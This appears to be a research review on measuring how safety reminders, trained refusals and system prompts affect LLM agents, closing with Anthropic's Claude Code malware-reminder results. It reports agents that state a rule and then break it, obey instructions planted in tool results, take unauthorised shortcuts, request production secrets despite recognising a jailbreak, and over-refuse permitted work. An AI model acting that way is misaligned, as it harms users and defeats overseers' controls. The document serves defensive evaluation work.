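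Agents sometimes state a rule and then break it. *REDAgentBench* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,661 attacks on agents with access to simulated files, email, a browser and a bank. It counted a violation only if the services' records confirmed it, for example by showing that money had left an account. Scoring from the agents' transcripts alone gave violation rates 8 to 12 points lower.

The researchers then checked what the agent had written before the harmful action in 2,846 confirmed violations. In 510 cases (18%), it had already stated the rule it went on to break. In 156 of those, it had also acknowledged that the action was forbidden or that it lacked permission. This happened most often when an attacker had planted false information in a source the agent was expected to trust, and rarely when someone simply asked for a forbidden action. Alibaba researchers led the work. The counts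 come from the company's Qwen-plus model, and another Alibaba model judged whether the agent had stated the rule. The 18% may not hold elsewhere.

The reasoning that Cartagena and Teixeira recorded from Claude Sonnet 4.5 may partly explain how this happens. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and resolved not to bypass any security measures. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and asked for four production secrets, including a database password. The controls blocked that request, but the same call would have succeeded in the runs without them. Claude acknowledged the risk and acted anyway in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs, according to a rough keyword search.

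Agents also break rules that they read during a task. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arrange care for patients, and in 76% of the runs they opened the guide that explains when they need consent. Many then booked appointments or released records without consent. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which covers 12 open models and 13,968 runs, every model broke the same rules more often when it found them in internal documents than when the user stated them.

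To test whether reminders help an agent that already knows the rule, Chen and colleagues replayed cases in which the agent had stated the rule and broken it. A reminder of the specific rule just before the action cut violations from about 88% to 14% and prevented 368 of 434 harmful actions. A general prompt to be careful had a moderate effect. Neutral text made almost no difference, so interruption alone does not explain the result.

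The reminder only repeated what the agent had already been told, so it probably worked by putting the rule next to the decision, where it could counter the planted information. But the test favored the reminder, because the researchers knew which rule each agent was about to break and could name it. A harness would have to predict the relevant rule or repeat every rule. The attackers also had no chance to adapt. An attacker who expects the reminder could invent an exception to the rule and plant it in a document. If an agent has reasoned, as Claude did, that access controls will catch any mistake, telling it that no such controls exist may work better than repeating the rule.

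### Making refusals reach the tool call

Because the JSON format of tool descriptions weakens refusals so much, Pan and colleagues built a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, its own model reads the request with plain-text descriptions of the tools and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If the model judges it safe, the request goes to the ordinary agent, which still uses JSON. Otherwise, the harness blocks the tools and starts the model's answer with a refusal.

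Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on harmful agent tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same check with JSON descriptions reached only 45.0%. On GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model, however, the JSON version refused more harmful requests than SafeKeep's plain-text version, 66% against 57%, but also handled far fewer harmless ones correctly. Pan and colleagues' scores imply that SafeKeep also lowered the share of harmless requests handled correctly, by 4 to 13 percentage points depending on the model.

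Training can also sometimes carry a refusal over to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, and none of these examples contained a tool call. In the three models with the clearest results, the rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points (Mistral-Nemo-12B), 54.8 (Hermes-3) and 19.6 (Llama-3.1-8B), while all three still called the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

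This counts against the idea that words and tool calls depend on entirely separate parts of a model, but it still fits Cartagena and Teixeira's weaker proposal that the two are partly separate. The other four models did not give clear results. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmless calls, Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating the text that opens a tool call, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests. Each model was trained only once, with the same settings, so better settings might have prevented these problems in some of them.

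A more direct approach is to train refusal as an action the model can choose. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, gave models a refusal tool that ends the run and records a reason. At each step, the model plans, optionally writes out a safety check, and then calls a tool, refuses or answers.

During training, the model makes four attempts at each task, and a second model compares them in pairs. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for a tie, so its safety score ranges from 0 to 3. Because the second model compares whole attempts, it can rank an agent that refuses immediately above one that opens a page of passwords before stopping. When Agarwal and colleagues scored each attempt separately, Qwen2.5-7B refused 79% of harmful tasks after training, whereas it refused 87% with paired comparisons.

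The effect of training depended on how each model behaved beforehand. Qwen2.5-7B refused 74% of harmful tasks before training, and its refusals of harmless tasks rose only from 13% to 15%. Phi-4 was overcautious before training, refusing 43% of harmless tasks. Training cut that to 19%, but its refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%, and direct prompt injections succeeded more often. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used the written safety check on only 0.1% of its turns.

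Agarwal and colleagues also gave the safety check and refusal tool to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without any extra training. Recorded refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5. GPT-5 had been safer than the zero suggests, because its average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was already 0.11 and fell only to 0.06. GPT-4o also began to refuse 19% of harmless tasks, and GPT-5 24%.

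## How compliance with reminders is measured

Researchers measure a reminder's effect by running the same requests with and without it, keeping the model, tools and system prompt unchanged. They compare how many harmful requests the agent refuses or carries out, and how much of the work it completes on harmless requests.

Let a be the share of harmful requests that the agent carries out without the reminder, and b the share with it. The reminder then removes

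1 − b/a

of the failures. If the agent carries out 20% of harmful requests without the reminder and 5% with it, the reminder removes 75% of the failures.

The ratio is unreliable when a is small. If a model fails on 2 of 200 requests, one fewer failure by chance can make a useless reminder appear to remove half of the failures, so a report should give a and b as well as the ratio. The ratio can also be negative, which means that the model failed more often with the reminder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested a reminder that quoted the suspicious text back to the agent. In one set of 15 runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the attack succeeded in 33% of runs without the reminder and 87% with it. Larger models mostly benefited from the same kind of reminder.

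### Why the harmless requests are indispensable

A reminder that made the agent refuse everything would remove 100% of the failures. Only the harmless set would reveal the problem.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from a greater willingness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless requests refused. The function z converts each share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. Then

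d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more willingness to refuse. Suppose the reminder that raised refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 95% also raised refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 20%. d′ is 2.49 both with and without the reminder, so the agent refuses more often but is no better at recognising harm.

System prompts seem to change a model's willingness to refuse more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under prompts that stressed different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. All 13 were more willing to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. More specific instructions lowered average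 response bias (c) from 0.51 to 0.36, while discriminability (d′) barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. The tests were single exchanges without tools, and the three strongest models were given only 28 to 30 requests each. A reminder that arrives just after an agent has opened a malicious file might improve discriminability more, because it can direct the model to evidence it has just read.

Counting refusals on the harmless set misses cases where an agent accepts a task but fails to finish it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete properly or by an unauthorised shortcut. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped its authority in 3% of runs but completed only 27% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks but overstepped in 57% of runs. The paper therefore also reports the share of runs in which the model completed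 the task without overstepping, which was 25% for Llama and 40% for Claude.

### What a reminder adds to refusal

The chance that both safeguards fail is

P(refusal fails) × P(reminder fails, given that refusal failed).

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 harmful requests and its trained refusals stop 800, leaving 200. If the reminder stops 90% of those, 20 get through. If it stops half, 100 get through.

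Testing the reminder by itself can't distinguish these cases. Suppose it stops 900 of the 1,000 requests in a model with no trained refusals. If it misses 10% of every kind of request, it stops 180 of the 200 that trained refusals miss, so 20 harmful requests get through when the two are combined. If it instead stops all 800 requests that trained refusals already stop, it stops only 100 of the other 200, so 100 get through. The reminder's success rate when tested alone is 90% in both cases.

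Trained refusals and reminders fail together when the same feature of a request defeats both. If a model doesn't refuse disguised spyware because it fails to recognise it, the reminder "refuse if this is malware" relies on the same faulty judgement.

Separately built systems can fail on the same inputs, a problem engineers met long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the same effect in checkers that approve or block an agent's actions. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that they should have blocked. 5.2% of the actions got past both, compared with about 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When an AI checker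 was paired with a list of fixed text-matching rules, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected. A trained refusal and a reminder act through a single model, so their failures probably overlap more like those of the two AI checkers, although Yang did not test reminders.

The results of the with-and-without test are enough to calculate how often the reminder fails on requests that trained refusal missed. For a model with trained refusals, a is the chance that refusal fails and b is the chance that both refusal and the reminder fail, so the rate is b/a. This holds as long as the reminder never turns a refusal into compliance.

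Researchers can also measure compliance on runs that have already gone wrong. Wang and colleagues took 111 runs in which one of three open models had obeyed an instruction hidden in a tool result. They returned to the point just before the harmful action, added a one-line warning and let the model continue. The warning rescued 52% of the runs for Qwen3-14B, 47% for Qwen3-32B and 20% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A run counted as rescued only if the agent dropped the attacker's action and carried on with the user's task, so these figures may leave out some attacks that the warning stopped. With the warning added in 32 harmless cases, Qwen3-14B still called a tool every time and chose the same function in 94% of them.

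This method needs a control, because some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt anyway. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by making the model always choose its most probable next token. Their runs began with prompt injections, so the results may not apply when users ask for harm directly.

### Separating training from the reminder

A complete experiment has four conditions. The table continues the invented example and shows how many of the 1,000 harmful requests the agent carries out, assuming it carries out all of them without either safeguard.

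| Condition | If failures are independent | If failures coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusal training only | 200 | 200 |
| Reminder only | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 20 | 100 |

Only the last row differs, so researchers can't work out the combined effect by testing each safeguard separately. They also need the "reminder only" condition to tell whether a reminder is weak in general or only on the requests that refusal misses.

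No published study appears to have tested a safety reminder in an agent under all four conditions. The difficulty is finding a suitable model without refusal training. A base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, lacks trained refusals, but it might ignore a reminder simply because it follows instructions poorly. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) makes a related comparison between two base models and chat models of the same size. After further training in an environment that rewarded harmful behaviour, both base models exploited the environment heavily, while the chat models did so little or not at all. This is evidence that safety training has a protective effect, but the study didn't test reminders.

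*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two models that differ only in their type of safety training. The same method could produce a model with no refusal training. Comparing two commercial releases is less informative, because they also differ in size, data and general ability.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) uses a design close to the four conditions, comparing a model before and after extra refusal training under three system prompts. Before the extra training, the model refused 59.0% of unsafe requests in an outside test, and a safety prompt raised this to 78.5%. Here a is 41.0% and b is 21.5%, so the prompt removed 48% of the failures. It also raised refusals of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formula above, d′ rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5, so most of the change was extra caution. The extra training reduced refusals of unsafe requests on this test to 17.0%,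 probably because the model treated the requests as outside the subject it had trained on. The study did not test the "reminder only" condition, because the starting model already had some refusals and the protective text was in the system prompt.

The closest substitute is a model whose refusals rarely work. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) selected 17 models that had complied with more than 80% of harmful instructions, then compared their violations and needless refusals with and without a general reminder to be responsible. The reminder consisted of one sentence in the system prompt and another after the user's instruction, so the comparison can't show which of the two had an effect, and neither was placed after a tool result.

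### Inserting instructions during a run

In two separate runs, the agent may take different paths before the reminder appears. Researchers can avoid this by recording one run, copying it up to a chosen point and adding the message to only one copy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) uses this method with agents that train other models. Partway through a run, the researchers gave one copy an instruction to switch strategy. Its final score was higher than that of the agent's own continuation on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. They also tried a message that asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, which helps separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the interruption.

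Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, applied a similar method to 165 web tasks. They ran each task on an incomplete or mistaken request, then replayed the run to 60% of its length and inserted a message from the user. They scored both versions against what the user finally wanted. The table shows the results when the message added a missing requirement.

| Model | Succeeded without the message | Succeeded with it | Changed from failure to success | Changed from success to failure |
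|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 70 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 55 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 52 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 35 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 32 | 2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14 | 36 | 27 | 5 |

The last two columns are useful because totals can hide new failures. DeepSeek gained 30 successes overall, but the message also coincided with five new failures. A safety test could use the same pairing to find harmless tasks that the agent finished only without the reminder. The gains are weak evidence of how agents respond to safety text, since these messages contained information the agent needed and came from a user it had good reason to obey.

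In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) placed reminders after tool results, where many harnesses put safety text. They ran a small coding model on 200 tasks, once without reminders and once with short corrections based on what the agent had seen so far. With reminders, it made fewer errors in all four categories they counted, including ignored tool errors and edits outside the task. Each run started the task from the beginning, so some of the difference could be due to chance. They then trained the model to behave as if it had seen the reminders. Without reminders in its context, the trained model made 222 errors, compared with 446 for the original. The training also included ordinary coding practice, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the reminders.

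Some benchmarks check whether agents follow reminders that a harness already uses. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks in Claude Code and two other harnesses. Harness reminders appeared in 158 of the tasks and had their own entries on the scoring checklist. Across all kinds of instructions, the models passed 80% to 86% of the individual checks but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks.

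A high score on such a checklist doesn't prove that the reminder worked, because the agent might have behaved the same way without it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) reran tasks with rules removed to find out what agents did by default. All twelve models did worse on rules that went against default behaviour, following 66% to 79% of them compared with 72% to 86% of all rules. The benchmark places its rules in system prompts, project files and similar sources, but not in tool results.

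*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) puts competing instructions in different kinds of message, including tool results. It shuffles the order of the user, tool and memory messages between trials to separate the effect of an instruction's source from the effect of how recently it appeared. Code scores every reply. A safety test should also vary how far into the run the reminder appears, since the coding agents in *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) followed instructions much less reliably as interactions grew longer.

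### How the comparison can go wrong

Researchers often change something else when they add a reminder. Anthropic's test suite for Claude Code, for example, adds a system prompt together with the malware reminder, so the improvement can't be credited to the reminder alone. The choice of comparison condition can also distort the measured effect. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found fewer successful attacks under a "Warning" prompt than under a "Trust" prompt for most models. If the "Trust" prompt made the agent less cautious, some of that difference came from the "Trust" prompt rather than the warning. A condition with no added text would separate the two effects.

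Scoring an agent's words instead of its logged actions misses cases where the agent acts first and then refuses in writing. Wang and colleagues scored words in their main tests, counting an attack as stopped whenever the agent's final response was a refusal. An agent's precautions can also mislead evaluators. Ding and colleagues describe a model that checked the state of a code repository and suggested a backup, then ran the destructive command that its system prompt prohibited.

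An agent may also avoid harm because it became confused and never reached the dangerous point. *AgentTrap* (2026) counts an attack as blocked only if the agent reached that point and then refused, warned or otherwise prevented the harm. It puts runs that never reached it in a separate category. Without that category, a reminder that only confused the agent would appear to prevent harm.

Most studies use another model as the grader, and these graders make systematic mistakes. Gupta and Tanwisuth had one person check 105 responses, and the automated labels matched that person's on only 72 (68.6%). Most disagreements were about whether an answer counted as safe help. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that adding a refusal phrase to the start of a harmful response could make safety classifiers label it harmless. One training dataset it examined had no examples of a refusal followed by harmful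 content, so a classifier could learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. This error could make a reminder look effective when it had only made the agent apologise before complying with a harmful request.

Scoring rules can also change a study's conclusions. Some checkers in Yang's study could send an action to a person for review. Counting this as a failure to stop the action, instead of a success, reversed five of the study's conclusions. Researchers testing reminders need to decide in advance how to count an agent that pauses and asks the user.

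Repeating a prompt gives less information than adding a new one. Suppose a test has 20 prompts and runs each of them 10 times. If n is the total number of runs, m the number of runs per prompt and ρ the correlation between runs of the same prompt, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With ρ at 0.8, the 200 runs are worth about 24. For a refusal rate near 50%, the margin of error is then about 20 percentage points, whereas treating the runs as independent would give 7. Huang and colleagues collected more than 37,000 verdicts from 60 tasks. When they allowed for the grouping of verdicts by task, they could not separate any model from the one ranked next to it.

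*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) tests cues that help agents notice mistakes in their use of tools. It runs each combination of three models, 90 tasks and five conditions once, for a total of 1,350 runs. This covers many tasks, but a change on any single task could be due to chance. Repeating each prompt a few times and analysing the repeats in groups would show how much results vary from run to run.

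A model may also behave more carefully if it recognises a test. Invented company names or a request that openly states its criminal purpose can reveal the test, and the measured failure rates will then be lower than in real use. If the reminder itself makes the model suspect a test, the model may refuse partly for that reason, and the whole effect will be wrongly attributed to the reminder's instructions. Test tasks based on real sessions reduce this risk. Reading the model's reasoning can identify some cases, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

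Finally, developers often replace their test prompts between releases. If one model refuses 80% of the old set and its successor refuses 90% of the new set, the new prompts may just be easier. Running both models on both sets would show whether the successor is better at refusing or the new prompts are easier. Even a small edit can change what a test measures. In an example from *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026), changing the name of a Slack channel in a test task changes what the agent has to do, though the edited task still passes a format check. The paper proposes a program that checks, before anyone compares scores, whether the facts defining the task are unchanged and whether the agent can still complete it.

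## Claude Code's malware reminder: refusal rates with and without it

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document of test results, with each major model. In the cards from September 2025 to February 2026, it reported how often its models refused malicious work in Claude Code with and without extra protective text, which included the malware reminder that follows a file read.

### Open requests, hidden malware and defensive work

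Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a test with three kinds of task. In the overt cases, the user asks for something plainly criminal, such as a script that encrypts all files and demands payment. In the covert cases, the request and the file names look innocent, but the file contains malicious code. For example, the user might ask for better error handling in App.jsx, which is actually malware. In the dual-use cases, the files are much like the covert ones, but the user wants help with defence, such as a report on what the malware does. The agent should refuse the overt and covert requests and do the dual-use work.

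The models had Claude Code's standard tools for running commands and reading and editing files. Anthropic first ran the tasks with no added safeguards, then with two that Claude Code was already using with customers. One was a system prompt with extra instructions on recognising defensive work and not improving malicious code. The other was the reminder, which told the model, after a file read, to check whether the file was malicious.

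| Measure | Sonnet 4, without safeguards | Sonnet 4, with both | Sonnet 4.5, without safeguards | Sonnet 4.5, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt requests refused | 80.00% | 98.89% | 95.56% | 100% |
| Covert requests refused | 77.00% | 95.33% | 52.42% | 96.31% |
| Dual-use tasks completed | 54.33% | 79.33% | 87.00% | 91.64% |

By the formula 1 − b/a, the safeguards removed 92% of Sonnet 4.5's failures on covert requests and 80% of Sonnet 4's.

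The reminder is designed for covert cases, where the request doesn't reveal that the program is malware. When a user openly asks for ransomware, the model has enough information to refuse before it calls a tool, and the request resembles those it learned to refuse in training. A request to improve a program's error handling gives it no such reason to refuse. The evidence arrives later, in a tool result, when the model is already working on the repair, and it can add the missing error messages without working out what the program is for. The reminder tells the model to consider the program's purpose, and it appears right after the code.

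Without safeguards, the newer model refused fewer covert requests than the older one. A commentary on the results, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, noted this regression and called the improvement on open requests "suspiciously strong". The dual-use results make the regression look less serious. Sonnet 4 completed only 54% of the defensive tasks, so it may have refused many covert requests because it tended to avoid any malicious file, whatever the user wanted.

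Because the covert and dual-use files were similar, the two scores together show how well each model took the user's purpose into account. If every unfinished dual-use task counts as a refusal, adding the protective text raised d′ from about 0.8 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4 and from about 1.2 to 3.2 for Sonnet 4.5. These figures are rough, since an agent can fail a task without refusing it, but the change is large. The protective text made the models better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, whereas Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts for ordinary chat had mostly raised or lowered the overall refusal rate.

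The added system prompt probably helped because it used the same rule as the test, which was to help defenders but not improve malicious code. With that rule, the model doesn't have to infer what the operator allows. The gain might be smaller on requests that the rule covers less clearly.

### A wider set of malicious requests

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* introduced a replacement suite with two sets of prompts. The malicious set has 49 prompts that the agent should refuse, on subjects such as malware, code for flooding a website with traffic, and software for monitoring people without their consent. The other set has 61 prompts, some harmless and some dual-use, for permitted work such as scanning a network, testing a website for weaknesses and analysing data from a penetration test (an authorised trial attack).

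Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results after small changes to a few of these prompts. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, for 490 malicious and 610 permitted runs per model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same suite, so the scores of all five models below, listed in order of release, are comparable.

| Model | Malicious requests refused, without safeguards | With both safeguards | Share of failures removed | Permitted work completed, without safeguards | With both safeguards |
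|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.16% | 84.29% | 70% | 94.43% | 98.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 87% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 89% | 84.92% | 86.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 88% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 98% | 91.75% | 95.59% |

Trained refusals improved with every release, so the protective text had fewer failures left to prevent. It raised the refusal rate by 36 percentage points for Opus 4.1 but by only 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the share of those failures that it prevented grew. For Opus 4.6, the text reduced failures to refuse from about 82 of the 490 malicious runs to two.

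Newer models may follow such text more closely. The Haiku 4.5 card supports this, because it also includes results for Claude Haiku 3.5, a much older model. Without safeguards, the two Haiku models had almost the same refusal rates, 70.00% and 69.39%. The same two safeguards removed 24% of the older model's failures and 88% of the newer one's. The two may have failed on different prompts, but a gap that large suggests that the effectiveness of protective text depends on how well the model follows it.

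Repeated runs of a prompt tend to give the same result, so the scores are less precise than they look. Opus 4.1's 77 remaining failures could have come from as few as eight of the 49 prompts. Anthropic reported only the totals, not the results for each prompt, so it is unclear whether the text failed completely on a few subjects or occasionally on many.

### Why permitted work also improved

In the table above, all five models completed more permitted work with the safeguards than without them, even though one might expect extra warnings to make an agent refuse more of everything. For Opus 4.6, the difference was about 23 of the 610 runs.

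This improvement seems to have come from rewriting the system prompt. In Anthropic's first test on the new suite, its existing safeguards made Haiku 4.5 refuse more of the permitted work. Anthropic then changed the system prompt again before releasing the model and repeated the test on all three models.

| Model | Measure | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Revised system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
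| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Malicious requests refused | 69.39% | 96.33% | 99.17% |
| | Permitted work completed | 88.85% | 81.48% | 87.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Malicious requests refused | 66.94% | 96.73% | 95.51% |
| | Permitted work completed | 97.54% | 92.79% | 100.00% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Malicious requests refused | 70.00% | 77.14% | 79.92% |
| | Permitted work completed | 81.97% | 59.27% | 66.60% |

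The original safeguards made all three models do less permitted work, although similar safeguards had the opposite effect in the earlier suite. This is possibly because the earlier dual-use tasks all involved defensive work on malicious files, which the system prompt explicitly permitted, while the new set also included network scans, website tests and entirely harmless requests. A prompt that lists one kind of permitted work may make a model more likely to refuse other kinds.

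With the new wording, Haiku 4.5 recovered most of the lost work and Sonnet 4.5 ended above its starting point, while their refusal rates for malicious requests barely changed. Haiku 3.5 remained well below its starting point. The original safeguards had made it more inclined to refuse and also worse at choosing what to refuse, with d′ falling from about 1.4 to 1.0.

Part of the gain in the five-model table may come from Claude Code's ordinary instructions rather than its safety text. Anthropic describes the first safeguard as the Claude Code system prompt with additional instructions, which suggests that the runs without safeguards also lacked the ordinary instructions. Those instructions might help an agent complete more permitted work. If the runs did lack them, the "without" column better represents a bare model with coding tools than Claude Code with only its safety text removed.

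### The 150-request coding test

Anthropic also gave its models 150 malicious coding requests that its usage policy prohibits. The models had the coding tools from its capability tests but no added safeguards. Trained refusals alone seemed to stop almost all of the requests. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Opus 4.1 refused 96.0% of them, Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7%, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused every one. Opus 4.6 refused 99.3%, or all but one, according to its system card. Sonnet 4 had done worse, with a safety score of 89.3%, or about 16 failures.

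Yet without safeguards, Opus 4.1 refused fewer than half of the malicious requests in the 49-prompt suite. It had tools in both tests, so access to tools alone cannot explain the difference. But the tools and prompts differed between the tests, so the gap in scores doesn't measure the effect of any single factor. The results do show that a near-perfect score on one set of harmful requests can be a poor predictor of the score on another.

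The contrast is even clearer for the older Haiku 3.5, which had a perfect score on the 150 requests but refused only 70% of the malicious prompts in the newer suite. The scoring may partly explain this. Anthropic labelled the result a "safety score", but the test as a whole assessed both willingness and ability to comply, so a weak model could look safe because it tried to write the malware and failed.

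By the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic considered the 150-request test saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models. The test could still reveal a sudden decline. Anthropic reported it once more for Opus 4.6, but the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview omits it.

### Two safeguards added together

In all these comparisons, Anthropic used either both safeguards or neither, so most of the improvement could have come from the system prompt or from the reminder. Either one alone might also have produced nearly all of it. In that case, removing the reminder would make little difference as long as the system prompt stayed, but the reminder would still help a lot if a developer used it without the system prompt.

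Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate on covert requests rose from 52.42% to 96.31%. The reminder could plausibly have caused this rise, since it prompted the model to consider the file right after reading it. But the system prompt already included an instruction not to improve malicious code, and a capable model might have applied that rule to the file without the reminder. Running the suite twice more, once with only the system prompt and once with only the reminder, would have separated their effects.

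The change to Haiku 4.5's system prompt is the closest thing to a separate test in the 2025 cards. Scores moved on both malicious and permitted requests, and Anthropic attributed the changes to the system prompt. This is evidence that the prompt's wording matters even when a reminder is present. There is no matching experiment in which Anthropic changed only the reminder.

Merging the overt and covert categories made the reminder's effect harder to isolate. The reminder is attached to file reads, so it has no effect if the agent never reads a file, as may happen when a user asks for new malware. The later suite's malicious score combines all 49 requests, and Anthropic did not say how many involved a malicious file. The large gains in the five-model table may therefore come more from the system prompt, which is present whether or not the agent reads a file.

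### The reminder becomes optional

Anthropic first reported on the reminder separately in April 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. In a new version of the test that always included the Claude Code system prompt, the reminder gave no additional security benefit for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore decided to use the reminder only with models whose security it improved, and to report whichever score was better.

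| Model | Reminder in the reported result | Malicious requests refused | Permitted work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 96.72% | 92.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 80.94% | 97.47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 83.31% | 93.84% |

Each row of the table is a different model, so the table doesn't compare scores with and without the reminder. Under Anthropic's rule, the reminder appears in Sonnet 4.6's row because it helped, so that model's low score doesn't mean the reminder made it worse. But the card gives no score for Sonnet 4.6 without the reminder or for the other two models with it, so the size of the effect can't be calculated from the card.

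These scores also can't be compared directly with the February ones, because Anthropic had since added 12 harder malicious prompts. These included requests to create ransomware, and earlier models did not consistently refuse them. Opus 4.6 refused 99.59% of malicious requests in February with both safeguards and 83.31% in April with the system prompt alone, but this 16-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reminder.

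Those prompts are enough to explain the drop. Suppose that Opus 4.6 still refused 99.59% of the original 49 and refused a share x of the new 12. Its overall score would be

(49 × 99.59% + 12x) / 61 = 83.31%

which gives x ≈ 17%. The model could have done exactly as well as before on the old prompts and simply failed most of the new ones. The calculation doesn't prove that it did, but it removes the need to blame the missing reminder.

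The April score also happens to be nearly the same as the February score without safeguards, 83.20%. Concluding from that match that the system prompt did nothing would be the same mistake in the other direction.

The reminder may have shown no benefit in the April test because it was redundant on some requests and absent on others. On the original prompts, the two safeguards together had already brought Opus 4.6 close to 100%, so if the system prompt could achieve most of that alone, the reminder had almost no failures left to prevent. The new prompts left far more room for improvement, but the reminder did not help there either, possibly because an agent writing ransomware from scratch has no malicious file to read. The test is weaker evidence about covert requests, which best suit a file-read reminder, because they are no longer scored separately.

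The result also applies only when the Claude Code system prompt is present. The reminder might still be useful in agents that companies build without that prompt, but the published tests don't cover that case.

Even so, Anthropic's decision was reasonable on the evidence it had, since a reminder that makes a model no safer still uses tokens and can cause needless refusals. In February, Anthropic still planned to use both safeguards with Opus 4.6, and it needed a separate test to find that one of them added no measurable safety benefit.

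### Tests with the system prompt alone

Sonnet 4.6 was the only model in the April table that still benefited from the reminder. According to Anthropic, its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also declined more work it should have done. Another later model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused malicious agentic requests about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the review *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*.

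By September 2026, the reported results no longer compared models with and without the reminder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, gives one score per model for each set of requests. Every model ran with the Claude Code system prompt but without the additional safeguards that might be present in real use. The suite now had 61 malicious and 61 permitted prompts, again with ten runs of each.

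| Measure, with the system prompt only | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 90.7% | 90.7% | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| Permitted work completed | 99.0% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

These models completed almost all the permitted work but failed to refuse 9% to 16% of the malicious requests. For Opus 5, that was about 100 of 610 runs. The old reminder might have prevented some of those failures or none, but there is no way to tell without scores from the same test with the reminder included. The February scores near 100% can't be used for comparison because the prompts have changed.

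The lower scores are not evidence that the newer models are less safe than Opus 4.6 either. The number of malicious prompts matches the April total of 61 (49 plus 12), but Anthropic warns that evaluation updates have changed earlier models' results between cards. For example, when a handful of prompts changed between the Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 cards, Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate without safeguards and Haiku 4.5's completion rate for permitted work each fell by about four points.

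This test did not include the reminder, so the September scores measure trained refusals and a system prompt. Some versions of Claude Code may still have used the reminder. In real use, Fable 5.1 also has classifiers that can block risky cybersecurity requests. In some products, they can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic expected these classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work because it had chosen a wide safety margin.

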